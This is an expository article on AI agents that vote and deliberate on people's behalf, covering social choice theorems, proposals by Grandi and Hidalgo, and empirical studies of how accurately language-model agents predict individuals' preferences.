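# Agent-mediated social choice: AI agents that vote and deliberate on people's behalf

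## Collective choice and the idea of a voting agent

Agent-mediated social choice is collective decision-making in which software agents state preferences, argue or cast ballots for the people they represent. An agent that does any of these things for one person is a voting agent, and that person is its principal. The term "agent-mediated social choice" comes from the title of a 2018 position paper by Umberto Grandi, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who wanted every citizen to have such an agent. Other authors call these agents avatars, digital twins, digital representatives or AI delegates. The idea remained theoretical for years because software was not capable enough, according to *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have made it possible to try the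 idea in practice.

A voting agent casts its ballot under the same kind of procedure that people use, and no agent can remove the problems in those procedures.

### Ballots, rules and two theorems

Social choice theory is the study of how a group gets from its members' preferences to a joint decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the field began in the eighteenth century with Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda and grew rapidly in the twentieth with the work of Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black.

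Suppose that nine residents must choose what to build on an empty lot. The options are a park, a library and a pool. Each resident ranks them, and the list of all nine rankings is the preference profile:

| Number of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Park | Library | Pool |
| 3 | Pool | Library | Park |
| 2 | Library | Pool | Park |

A ballot is whatever each resident has to submit, which may be much less than a full ranking. A voting rule is the procedure that turns the ballots into an outcome, and three common rules pick three different winners from the same residents' preferences. Under plurality, each ballot names one option and the most-named option wins, so the residents get a park, by four votes to three for the pool and two for the library. Under approval voting, each resident ticks every option they find acceptable. If the four park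 supporters tick only the park, the three pool supporters only the pool, and the other two both the library and the pool, the pool wins with five ticks. The Borda count uses the whole ranking and, with three options, gives two points for a first place and one for a second. The library then wins with eleven points, against eight each for the park and the pool.

Condorcet's method compares options two at a time. The library beats the park by five to four and the pool by six to three. Felsenthal (2010), in a catalogue of voting paradoxes, calls an option that wins all its pairwise contests a Condorcet winner, and counts it as a paradox when such an option loses the election. Plurality produces that paradox here by electing the park, which would lose to either of the others head to head. The Borda count and the pairwise method both choose the library in this case, but they do not always agree,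 and the argument over which should prevail goes back to Borda and Condorcet themselves (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Voting Methods*).

There may also be no Condorcet winner. Suppose Ana ranks the options park, library, pool; Ben ranks them library, pool, park; and Carla ranks them pool, park, library. A majority then prefers the park to the library (Ana and Carla), the library to the pool (Ana and Ben), and the pool to the park (Ben and Carla). Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle because a different pair of people makes up each majority. Whichever option is built, two of the three people would have preferred the same alternative.

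The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) examines which procedures can derive a collective ranking from individual ones. Arrow wanted a procedure that works for every possible profile of individual rankings and always yields a consistent collective ranking. He added two demands that seem modest. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must agree, and the group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only procedure that meets all these demands is a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

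Plurality does not meet the last demand. If the three pool supporters lost interest in swimming and ranked the library first, the library would overtake the park by five votes to four, although nobody had changed their view of the library against the park. This matters most where participants can propose options themselves. *Interactive Democracy* (Brill, 2018) describes how supporters of one city budget could submit a near copy of the rival budget, split its vote and win comfortably.

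The second theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, applies to any rule that picks a single winner without drawing lots and under which at least three options can win. Under such a rule, either one voter dictates the result or, in some situations, a voter can do better by casting a ballot that differs from his or her true preferences. In the example, the pool supporters could get their second choice instead of their last by naming the library together, and in a closer race one voter would be enough. Strategic voting takes more information and effort than most people can give it, but software may be able to supply both.

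Both theorems limit what voting agents can achieve. Even if every agent copied its principal perfectly, somebody would still have to choose between the voting rule under which the park wins and the one under which the library wins.

### More votes than attention

AI agents might help with voters' shortage of attention. Representative democracy reduces the demand on their attention by bundling proposals. As Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) explain in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, each party or candidate stands for a package of proposals, so voters have only a few packages to compare, but there is no guarantee that any of them fits. Direct democracy lets people decide on each proposal separately, but then they have to keep up with all of them.

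Experience suggests that few people take part even when they can vote online. Grandi cites Madrid, where 8% of eligible residents voted electronically on the renovation of one of the city's most important squares. César Hidalgo, a physicist who co-wrote the 2024 paper, gives two more examples on the website *Augmented Democracy*. The Decide Madrid platform let users vote on how to spend 30 million euros of public investment in one round, but only a few proposals ever received more than a few dozen votes. Chile's Senador Virtual has polled citizens on bills before the senate for more than a decade and draws a few thousand votes per bill. Hidalgo concludes that people lack the time and "cognitive bandwidth" for direct democracy, and that better communication technology will not help.

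The figures are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it. The Madrid square was a single question, so the 8% turnout cannot reflect fatigue from too many votes. Grandi links the low turnout to the paradox of voting described by the economist Anthony Downs, in which voting takes more time and effort than the voter's expected benefit justifies, since one ballot hardly ever changes the result. An agent would reduce that time and effort. But some of the 92% who didn't vote may have had no opinion about the square, and an agent that voted for them would have had to make one up.

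Even full turnout might not be desirable. Hilbert (2007), in *Digital Processes and Democratic Theory*, examined a "pushbutton democracy" in which people settle everything by referendum from home. He expected the decisions to be hasty and inconsistent with one another, and he warned that without a polling booth, nobody can be sure that others in the house aren't pressuring the voter.

### Grandi's voting avatars

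Grandi set out the proposal partly as a short story. Sylvia lives in a world where every citizen has a voting avatar. A central voting authority has authenticated hers to vote on her behalf, and only she can instruct it. Each morning she receives the day's political agenda, which covers local to global issues, and on most days she ignores it. Her avatar has already searched the internet for opinions, consulted influential avatars and prepared a provisional vote on every item. During the day it follows the debates and revises those votes, acting only as strategically as she allows. She leaves the "strategic voting" button unchecked, as most of her friends say they do.

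The avatar has learned Sylvia's views over years from the votes she still casts in person every month, her emails, her conversations on social media, and the talks they have whenever it gets something wrong. The night before, it had suggested voting against extra visas for refugees from the Mars colonies, based on some dubious sources she had opened out of curiosity. They corrected this in a five-minute discussion, which she felt also helped her form a firmer view. When a bill interests her, she can see the proposed vote with a summary of the reasons, articles by authors she trusts, extracts from her own emails and a list of her past decisions. She ignores a yellow warning that the vote conflicts with what she said about the energy market two months ago.

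The Mars episode is light-hearted, but the problem it illustrates is real. Reading an opinion can leave the same trace in someone's data as holding it.

Grandi claimed that researchers already had many of the parts for a voting avatar. Machine learning could infer a voter's views from past choices. Work on combinatorial voting offered compact ways to write down preferences over many connected issues, and the theory of judgment aggregation explained the contradictions that arise when a group decides such issues one by one. Research on argumentation could help an avatar find the stronger side of a debate, and models of trust and reputation could help it decide whom to listen to. Grandi also saw a benefit for social choice theory. Theorists routinely assume that voters are fully rational and have complete knowledge, and software comes closer to this than people do.

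With avatars, some procedures that are too tiresome for human voters would also become practical. One is iterative voting, which repeats an election so that voters can react to each result until the outcome settles. The evidence for it is mixed. In *Interaction and Expressivity in Collective Decision-Making* (2022), Grandi reports simulations and a laboratory experiment in which repetition improved the result. He also mentions a similar experiment by other researchers that found no statistically significant gain, in situations with less room for improvement.

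The 2018 paper ends with four challenges. The first is representing a voter's views, which may require both computer science and political science. The second is security, including the risk that detailed records of people's views and votes make it easier to buy or influence votes. Third, an avatar must be able to explain its behaviour in terms that its principal understands and finds convincing. The fourth is ethical and legal, and concerns how much autonomy an avatar should have and the legal status of decisions made by avatars. Grandi suggested a modest start: decision aids built on vote-matching websites, such as Stemwijzer in the Netherlands. The list doesn't include the danger that millions of avatars running on the same language model may all make the same mistake, because the technology barely existed in 2018.

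### Augmented democracy and other proposals

Hidalgo arrived at a similar idea, augmented democracy, independently in January 2018 and presented it in a TED talk that year. Each user has a digital twin that predicts how the user would vote on a bill before parliament. The twin draws on what the user tells it, including corrections of wrong predictions, and, if the user agrees, on reading habits, purchases or social media activity. Adding up the predictions gives an estimate of the support the bill would have had in a direct vote.

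The two proposals differ on who holds power over the system. Grandi's avatars cast votes that count, and an elected government's bureaucracy sets their agenda. Hidalgo wanted unofficial experiments with no effect on policy and no central platform. Users would keep their data in personal stores, choose a prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and switch whenever they liked. Hidalgo also pointed out that the scheme includes present-day democracy as a special case, in which every twin copies the vote of its user's elected representative. At the time, Hidalgo thought the technology was not ready for competent twins.

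Software proxies have an earlier history, though a more limited one than later authors suggest. Anthis and colleagues trace the idea of agents as political representatives to two works of the 2000s. *A role-based mobile-agent approach to support e-democracy* (Cabri, Ferrari and Leonardi, 2005) deals with software agents for tasks such as attending conventions and voting for a candidate, but its main aim was to help developers build such applications. The second work, Hilbert's study, has a scenario called "deliberationware", its most futuristic, in which software agents feed everyone's opinions into a system that works out a common will. Hilbert meant this to work without delegation or representation, so the agents convey people's opinions rather than act as their representatives.

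Language models have since revived the stronger version. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate that would vote on every piece of legislation, while leaving the citizen free to step in. The main obstacle, Lavi acknowledges, is that only people in power could set up such a system, and it would take their power away.

### Representatives, mediators and simulations

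Voting agents are easily confused with two other uses of AI in group decisions, mediators and simulations. An AI mediator helps people who are taking part themselves. The best-known example, the Habermas Machine, drafts group statements from participants' written opinions and revises them in response to their critiques. A mediator can handle a great deal of input, but Anthis and colleagues observe that a human still has to supply each contribution when it is needed. A simulation predicts what people would say, usually for research or to test a policy, and those people need not take part or even know about it.

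A voting agent stands in for an absent person in a real decision. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define representation as making an individual's preferences present in the process through a proxy. This is a stricter standard than most simulations have to meet. A model that correctly predicts the average opinion of retired teachers may be good enough for a survey, but it would misrepresent a retired teacher who disagrees with that average.

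The three roles can occur in one system. In the experiments by Anthis and colleagues, an agent interviews a participant and then speaks for that person in a discussion, which makes it a representative. A separate "Policy Writer" agent drafts the group's text between rounds, as a mediator would. In the development runs, the researchers used personas invented by a language model instead of participants.

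The line between a representative and a simulation is harder to draw, and depends largely on whether the person can intervene. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (2026), Low and Duys class augmented democracy as simulation because they think people get no further say once their twin exists. Their own public platform, Habermolt, uses agents that interview people, deliberate for them and come back for revision. Their objection to augmented democracy is unfair to Hidalgo's original proposal, in which users correct their twins and can withdraw their data. It does apply to the 2024 test by Gudiño and colleagues, who trained models on answers volunteers gave during Brazil's 2022 election. Those models predicted choices without acting on anyone's instructions.

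### From a preference to an outcome

A voting agent turns the preferences of the person it represents, its principal, into a vote in several steps. First it has to learn those preferences from questions, interviews, past choices or other data, which social choice theorists call elicitation. Then it has to represent the principal on questions that the principal may never have considered. Its success is measured by fidelity, which is how closely what it says or votes matches what the principal would have said or voted. The agent may then deliberate with other agents and perhaps shift its position. Or it may delegate, as in liquid democracy, where each person can vote directly or pass the vote to someone who may pass it on again. Next it casts a sincere or strategic ballot, and a voting rule turns all the ballots into an outcome.

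How much an early mistake matters depends on the later steps. Suppose the nine residents had agents, and one agent mistook its principal, a park supporter, for a pool supporter with the ranking pool, library, park. Under plurality, the pool would now win by four votes to three, so the mistake would change what the town builds. Under the Borda count, the library would still win, with eleven points to the pool's ten.

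The last step is correction, when the principal looks at what the agent has done and changes it. Low and Duys designed this part of Habermolt as an afterthought but came to regard it as the most important. Each agent could email its principal about the position the principal was most likely to dispute. Low and Duys found that getting people to come back and look was at least as hard as representing them.

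## How an agent learns a person's preferences, and how often it is right

A voting agent can learn about the person it represents from a demographic profile, a stated ideology, past choices, an interview or stored records such as emails. The simplest way to turn that information into a vote is prompting, which means giving the information to a language model as text and asking how the person would answer. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal parameters using examples of choices that people have made. An ordinary predictive model, such as a set of decision trees, learns statistical patterns from a table of answers without using a language model.

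Researchers measure fidelity by holding back some of a person's answers, having the agent predict them and counting the matches. The percentages are hard to compare across studies because guessing gets half of two-way choices right, but far fewer when a question has many possible answers.

### Demographics and stated ideology

The Brazilian experiment by Gudiño and colleagues shows how much an agent can learn from a short profile. During the 2022 presidential election, a website called Brazucracia showed volunteers pairs of policy proposals and asked which they preferred. Most of the 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on the left and Jair Bolsonaro on the right. One pair, for example, consisted of action against tax evasion and further privatisation of state-owned companies. The data contain 8,719 choices by 267 participants, or about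 33 each. The proposals make 2,211 possible pairs, so the average participant judged at most 1.5% of them.

The researchers randomly split the participants in half, fine-tuned six language models on the choices of the first half, and tested them on the second. Each training example gave a participant's age, sex, education, location and political ideology, followed by two proposals and the participant's choice. Every pair of proposals appeared in both orders, since language models often favour an option because of its position. Without fine-tuning, the models always picked whichever proposal came first.

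The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, predicted 76.7% of the test participants' choices correctly. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 70.4%, and Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B each got just over 69%. BERT, an older and smaller model included for comparison, did no better than chance. All these models are now several generations old.

The models were given the test participants' profiles but none of their choices, so they predicted the same vote for any two people with the same profile, even if those people disagreed. But the models were also given the other half of the group's choices among the same 67 proposals, so they could score well partly by learning which proposals almost everyone liked. That would be little help to an agent voting on a bill that nobody has given an opinion on yet.

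Gudiño and colleagues compared the models with a "bundle rule", which represents the packages on offer in a representative democracy by assuming that people always prefer the proposals of the candidate who shares their ideology. They sorted the choices by the participant's ideology and the source of the chosen proposal, and the models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For example, when left-wing participants chose a proposal from Lula's programme, every model predicted at least 80% of the choices correctly, compared with 71% for the rule. The three exceptions all involved left-wing participants who chose a proposal from Bolsonaro's programme. The models also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals by the same candidate, which the bundle rule cannot predict. The models had therefore learned more than party lines, although the general popularity of some proposals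 may account for some of the difference.

Many predictions changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Falcon 7B generally gave the same answer in both orders more than 70% of the time. LLaMA-2 7B, the most accurate model, fell below that level.

### Estimating what the group wants

In the second half of the study, Gudiño and colleagues tested whether the models could help estimate the preferences of all 267 participants from a small sample. They gave each proposal a win rate, the share of its pairings that it won. They compared the win rates from a sample with those from the whole group using R-squared, which reaches 100% when the two sets line up perfectly.

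A random 5% of participants, about 13 people, gave an R-squared of about 30%. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on those people's choices and used it to predict the choices of another fifth of the participants, about 50 people, from their profiles. Adding these predictions raised R-squared to about 75%. The gain shrank to 7–10 percentage points when the sample was a quarter of the participants. The gain was larger when the model also received some of each participant's own choices, probably because past choices reveal more about a person than a profile does.

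A group estimate can be good even when many individual predictions are wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. In his doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), the study's first author, Jairo Gudiño-Rosero, argues that a little demographic information may be enough for useful predictions about a group, so designers could collect less personal data. This works for estimating a group's opinion, but a person whose agent votes the wrong way gains nothing when a stranger's agent makes the opposite mistake. The result also covers only these 267 volunteers, who leaned left, so it can't be generalized to all Brazilians.

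### Stated priorities

People can also tell an agent what they care about. Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLM Voting* using participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend a public budget. In an earlier online experiment, 180 university students had voted on 24 projects in Zurich, with a budget of 60,000 Swiss francs. The projects differed in district, cost and topic (nature, culture or transport). The researchers gave the same list to 180 agents running on GPT-4 Turbo and another 180 on LLaMA-2 70B. In the main version, every voter picked exactly five projects.

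Some agents received a persona, a short description drawn from one student's survey answers. It gave the student's district and favourite type of project, and how much district, type and cost mattered to them. Yang and colleagues scored each agent's ballot against its student's by dividing the number of projects that both picked by the number that at least one picked. Two five-project ballots with two projects in common score 0.25, and random ballots would average about 0.13. Personas raised the average score from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-4 and from 0.14 to 0.21 for LLaMA-2. GPT-4 agents with personas therefore shared, on average, little more than two of five projects with the student they were meant to match.

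Personas brought the GPT-4 agents' collective ranking of the projects closer to the students' ranking. On a scale where 0 means no relation between two rankings and 1 means that they are identical, the agents scored 0.39 without personas and 0.54 with them. Personas also corrected a stereotype. When the agents were told only that they were university students in Zurich, they voted heavily for transport, especially cycling projects.

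But the GPT-4 agents took their personas too literally. The students gave only about half of their votes to projects that matched their own district and favourite type, whereas agents with personas voted for such projects much more often. Yang and colleagues suggest that the students were also thinking of other people's interests. A list of priorities leaves those interests out, so an agent that has only the list will make its principal look more selfish.

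The agents' votes were also too similar to one another. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, made them more varied. For GPT-4 agents without personas, raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the average difference between ballots from 0.44 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 means no projects in common. The match with the students' collective ranking fell only from 0.39 to 0.37. Higher temperatures produced as much variety as the students showed, but the votes became more random and less accurate.

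The trade is a bad one for a voting agent, because the added variety comes from chance rather than from the principal. An agent run twice for the same student might cast two different ballots. The trade seems to sacrifice little if the aim is to imitate a crowd.

A plausible explanation did not mean that a vote was accurate either. When the researchers reversed the list of projects, the LLaMA-2 agents' collective ranking changed drastically, yet each agent gave convincing reasons for its vote. Asking agents to reflect on their preferences before voting did not bring their ballots closer to the students'.

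### Interviews and long surveys

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed test of richer information. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories, work, health, money and political views. Participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

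Park and colleagues first built the agents with GPT-4o, then repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5 in a 2026 revision. The prompting results below come from that revision. Before testing an agent on a survey question, they removed that question from its input. They also dropped 27 questions that overlapped with the interview.

| Information used | Method | Answers matched on 150 survey questions |
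|---|---|---|
| None (the group's most common answer) | Counting | 59.3% |
| Demographics | Prompting | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote | Prompting | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | Prompting | 69.3% |
| Interview | Prompting | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | Prompting | 72.8% |
| Demographics and other survey answers | Decision trees | 72.6% |
| Demographics | Fine-tuning | 62.2% |
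| Interview and other survey answers | Fine-tuning | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers | Asking again after two weeks | 79.5% |

Predicting from demographics was hardly more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. An interview added about nine points, and so did answers to other survey questions. Interviews worked best for questions about background, work, religion and well-being, and survey answers worked best for questions about attitudes. The interview stated the answer to only about one question in ten, but it gave the model grounds to infer about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

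An agent may not need a full two-hour interview. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But the remaining fragments came from throughout a long conversation, so a 24-minute interview might produce a less accurate agent.

The choice of method matters less than the table suggests. Decision trees matched the best prompted agents, but they had learned from about 840 other participants' answers to each question. Fine-tuning, which raised a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 69.0% to 75.2%, also used other people's answers to the test questions. Such answers don't exist for a new proposal unless somebody first polls a sample of voters. Decision trees also gained little from interviews, reaching 61.6% with a numerical summary of each transcript, about the same as with demographics alone. Prompting is therefore the practical choice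 when the question is new and the principal has explained their views in their own words. Low and Duys's Habermolt platform starts from the same kind of explanation.

### The right ceiling, and what an average can hide

When people answered the same questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answer only 79.5% of the time (last row of the table). Some had changed their minds, and others had no firm opinion or had misread the question. Even a perfect copy of a person's first answers would therefore miss about a fifth of the second set, so nobody should expect an agent to reach 100%.

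Researchers therefore often divide an agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency. As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains, a score of 1.0 means that the agent matches the person's answers as well as the person matches their own answers from two weeks earlier. By this measure, Park and colleagues' agents scored 0.92 with interviews and surveys combined, 0.88 with interviews alone and 0.77 with demographics. With GPT-4o, the scores had been 0.86, 0.83 and 0.71.

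A person's consistency is the right standard because it separates the agent's mistakes from the person's own wavering, but an agent that knows her settled view could in principle exceed it. Suppose she would answer yes to a question nine times in ten. Two of her answers would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while an agent that always answered yes would match her 90% of the time.

The adjusted scores also overstate how well agents do, since even always guessing the group's most common answer would score about 0.75. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that guess's accuracy (59.3%) and people's own consistency (79.5%) an agent closes. Agents built from demographics close about a twentieth of the gap, those built from interviews half, and those built from both interviews and surveys two thirds.

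An agent can also have high average accuracy and still do badly on the questions that need a vote. If 90% of people agree on each of eight proposals and opinion is evenly split on two others, an agent that knows nothing about its principal and always sides with the majority will be right 82% of the time on average. But it will be right only half the time on the two contested proposals, where a few wrong votes can change the outcome.

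Correlation measures whether agents' answers differ from one another in the same way as their principals' answers do, so an agent that gives everyone the majority answer gets no credit. Park and colleagues' best prompted agents had clearly learned something about individuals. On yes-or-no questions, the correlation between their answers and their principals' was 0.76, compared with 0.88 between people's own first and second answers.

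### When five hundred answers add little

A second large test, using the public data set Twin-2K-500, was much less encouraging. The data set contains about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. Digital twins based on these answers had done well at first. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives their average accuracy as 71.7%, or about 87.7% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers.

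Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies and put the same questions to their twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, from attitudes to hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news article. Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's, so a twin that misses by one point on a seven-point scale still scores 0.83. Twins given hundreds of answers about a person averaged 0.748, barely above the 0.746 for twins given only 14 demographic facts. A model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

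They did help the twins tell people apart a little. The average correlation with people's real answers rose from 0.145 with demographics to 0.197 with the full set, though correlations were lower on political questions. Peng and colleagues give the example of two similar people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which is the right order but still one point off for each person. An agent that has to turn such a rating into a yes or a no could therefore put its principal on the wrong side even when it gets the order right.

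Newer models do not seem to be the main reason the two studies differ. Park and colleagues gained about four points by moving from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none of their set-ups got above a correlation of 0.232. The choice of questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues tested their agents on a survey after showing them the person's other answers to it, while many of Peng and colleagues' questions had little to do with anything the twins had seen. Financial interests may also have influenced Park and colleagues' more favourable results, since three of them co-founded Simile, a company that sells this kind of simulation, although they designed the study and collected the data before founding the company.

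A voting agent will face both situations. An agent that has interviewed its principal could predict their vote fairly well in a national abortion vote, which resembles the questions in a social survey. But a proposal to reroute a bus line may be as unrelated to anything the principal has said as the new studies were to the 500 answers.

### Behaviour and stored records

What people say about themselves is also a poor guide to what they do when money is at stake. In Park and colleagues' economic games, participants decided how much to share with others or contribute to a common fund. No prompted agent, with or without an interview, predicted their choices better than the group average did. The agents' choices were closer than people's to the ones that earn the most money. This could matter when people vote on whether to pay for something that mostly benefits others.

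Records of behaviour might supply the missing information. Park and colleagues point to earlier work in which a model predicted people's next actions from a log of everyday computer use that they had agreed to share. A personal assistant's memory of past conversations would be a similar source, and using it would take no extra time for the principal. But predicting somebody's next action on a computer is different from predicting their vote, and, as in Grandi's Mars episode, a log doesn't show whether people agree with what they read. An agent that relies on such records would therefore still have to ask the principal.

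### Better for some people than for others

In the Brazilian experiment, all six language models predicted left-wing participants more accurately than centrists or conservatives, and people with a degree more accurately than those without one. Gudiño and colleagues trained the models for this comparison on equal numbers from each group, so a shortage of conservatives in the data does not explain the gap. Some models were more accurate for women and others for men. Peng and colleagues found higher accuracy for people with more education and income, and for political moderates. Such gaps can change the result of a close vote, because the models make more mistakes about voters on one side.

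Richer information can narrow the accuracy gaps between groups. With demographics alone, Park and colleagues' agents were 7.9 percentage points more accurate for the best-predicted ideological group than for the worst. Interviews and surveys together reduced this gap to 5.2 points. The consistency of people's own answers differed by the same amount between ideological groups, so some of the apparent unequal treatment may come from some groups giving less stable answers. The gap between education groups fell from 6.9 points to 2.7, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9. An interview alone left the ideological gap at 6.9 points, not reliably smaller than with demographics.

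## What counts as representing someone faithfully

The accuracy figures above show how often an agent gives the answer its principal would give. In a real decision, an agent may have to match more than that answer, or less. Suppose a resident wants the town to build a library because her flat is too noisy to read in. Her agent votes for the library, but argues that it would help schoolchildren. The reason makes no difference in a plain vote, but it could in a discussion about what kind of library to build, and the town might build one for schoolchildren that is too noisy for her. If a park is far ahead in the count, though, the agent could even vote for a pool without changing what the town builds.

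Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for a standard of outcome equivalence, under which an agent represents a person well if the group reaches the result it would have reached with that person present.

### Outcome equivalence

The model describes each person by a behaviour, π(u | x), which gives the probability that the person takes action u in situation x, where an action is anything they might say or do. The behaviour profile is the list of everyone's behaviours. A decision mechanism takes the current situation and everyone's actions and produces the next situation. After a fixed number of steps, the last situation is the outcome. A negotiation has many steps, while an ordinary election has only one, in which voters hand in ballots and the voting rule picks a winner.

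Let π* be the profile when everyone acts in person, and π̃ the profile when agents stand in for some or all of them. The strictest demand is that the two profiles are identical:

π̃(u | x) = π*(u | x) for every action u and every situation x

One standard of faithful representation requires an agent to do exactly what its principal would do, with the same probabilities, in every situation. Jarrett and colleagues call such agents digital clones. They consider the standard too strong because a clone must copy even habits of speech that have no bearing on the decision. They also consider it too weak as a guide to imperfect copies, because a small difference in an early remark can draw a different reply and grow as the discussion goes on.

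A looser requirement is that the agents produce the same average score as their principals would, one step ahead. The score, Q, assigns a number to every combination of situation and actions, and is averaged after the mechanism has produced the next situation and everyone has responded to it. The agents' profile is equivalent to the principals' if these averages match for every mechanism and every score in the sets being considered. If those sets include all possible mechanisms and scores, only clones pass, because one possible score gives a point for saying "please", and its average would differ if an agent said it more or less often than its principal.

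The loosest demand, which Jarrett and colleagues prefer, compares average scores only at the end of the process. Differences that the mechanism ignores then drop out. They proved that, under a mild technical condition, the three standards are nested: every clone passes the one-step test, and every profile that passes the one-step test also passes the test at the end. Their measure of how far agents fall short is called representativity:

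Representativity(π*, π̃) = max L(E*[Q(ω)], Ẽ[Q(ω)])

Here ω is the outcome and Q(ω) lists how much each participant values it. E* is the average when the principals act in person, Ẽ is the average with agents, and L measures the difference between these averages. The "max" is the largest such difference across mechanisms and scores. Despite the name, zero means perfect representation and higher numbers are worse.

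Suppose the nine residents are choosing between a park, a library and a pool, and one pool supporter's agent mistakes the library for its principal's favourite. The agent ranks the library above the pool and, under approval voting, approves only the library.

| Voting rule | Result with everyone present | Result with the mistaken agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Park 4, pool 3, library 2 | Park 4, library 3, pool 2 |
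| Borda count | Library 11, park 8, pool 8 | Library 12, park 8, pool 7 |
| Approval | Pool 5, park 4, library 2 | Pool 4, park 4, library 3 |

The agent casts the wrong ballot every time, but under plurality and the Borda count it is outcome-equivalent to its principal, meaning the result is the same as if the principal had voted. Under approval voting, the wrong ballot turns a win for the pool into a tie. The agent therefore fails if it has to be outcome-equivalent under all three rules.

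Whether the agent passes under plurality also depends on how the neighbours vote. If one of the park supporters had voted for the pool, the pool would have won by four votes to three, but the same mistake by the agent would have turned that win into a three-way tie. In an election with a million voters, an agent that always voted against its principal would almost always pass the test of outcome equivalence, because one ballot hardly ever changes the result. Outcome equivalence is a poor test of a single agent in a large vote, but it becomes harder to pass when agents replace many voters at once.

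Oddly, agents can also score badly on representativity even when they get their principals a better result. Suppose the agents of all three pool supporters vote strategically for the library under plurality, so that their principals get their second choice instead of their last. This still counts against the agents, because their principals would have brought about a different result.

### The experiment with written critiques

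Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on data from the Habermas Machine experiments, which covered 1,662 discussions and 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. In each discussion, three to five participants gave the AI mediator their written opinions on a political question, such as whether to introduce a universal basic income, and then critiqued its draft statement.

The agents wrote only the critiques. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters. They used 1,332 of the discussions for training and the other 330 for testing, with no person or question in both sets. Each agent received the question, the draft, its principal's own opinion on that question, and the opinions and critiques the principal had written on other questions. In trials with the smaller model, these writings on other questions were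 much more useful than demographics or a list of positions on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

One participant supported a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The fine-tuned 30B agent expressed both the support and the fear. The fine-tuned 1B agent only praised the draft, while the 30B model without fine-tuning questioned whether the tax was needed.

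The researchers measured the effect on the outcome with a separate model that predicted how much each participant would agree with a statement. Predicted agreement with the final statement was significantly lower when the critiques came from models without fine-tuning than when they came from humans. Fine-tuned agents produced about the same predicted agreement as humans, whether they replaced one participant or the whole group.

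A much larger language model, PaLM 2, also compared the final statements with those that the human critiques had produced. When an agent replaced one participant, all the models did about equally well, and even the 1B model without fine-tuning came within 13% of the best possible score. When agents replaced everyone, that model scored 30% below the best possible score, and the fine-tuned 30B model did notably better. Jarrett and colleagues suspect that the mediator ignores critiques that differ sharply from the rest. If so, the good results for single agents are due more to the mediator than to the agents, because replacing a dissenter changes little if the mediator would have ignored her critique anyway.

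The agents' task was also easy because their principals had already stated an opinion on the question, whereas an agent for an absent voter would often have to work out the voter's opinion first. No participant judged the new statements, and Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that a model's prediction of agreement cannot replace human endorsement. They also tested only one mechanism, so they did not look for the worst case that their formula calls for. They intend such agents for simulations that help improve decision procedures, not as substitutes for human accountability.

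### Delegates and trustees

Did the three agents that voted for the library instead of the pool do anything wrong? Political theorists have long disagreed about cases like this. A delegate votes as the people it represents would vote, while a trustee uses its own judgement about what is best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, the delegate view is most strongly associated with James Madison, a framer of the American constitution. The British politician Edmund Burke gave the best-known defence of the trustee view.

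In his 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke rejected a colleague's view that voters' instructions should bind their member of parliament. He argued that making laws takes reason and judgement, and that it makes no sense to decide before the discussion, or to have one group hear the arguments while another, perhaps three hundred miles away, draws the conclusion. According to an editor's note to *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke acted on these principles, and by 1780 he had made his constituents so unhappy that he withdrew from the election.

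Distance is no longer much of an obstacle, since an agent can put a new argument to its principal in seconds. But the principal may not have time to consider the argument, so Burke's problem remains, because the agent has heard a debate that the principal hasn't.

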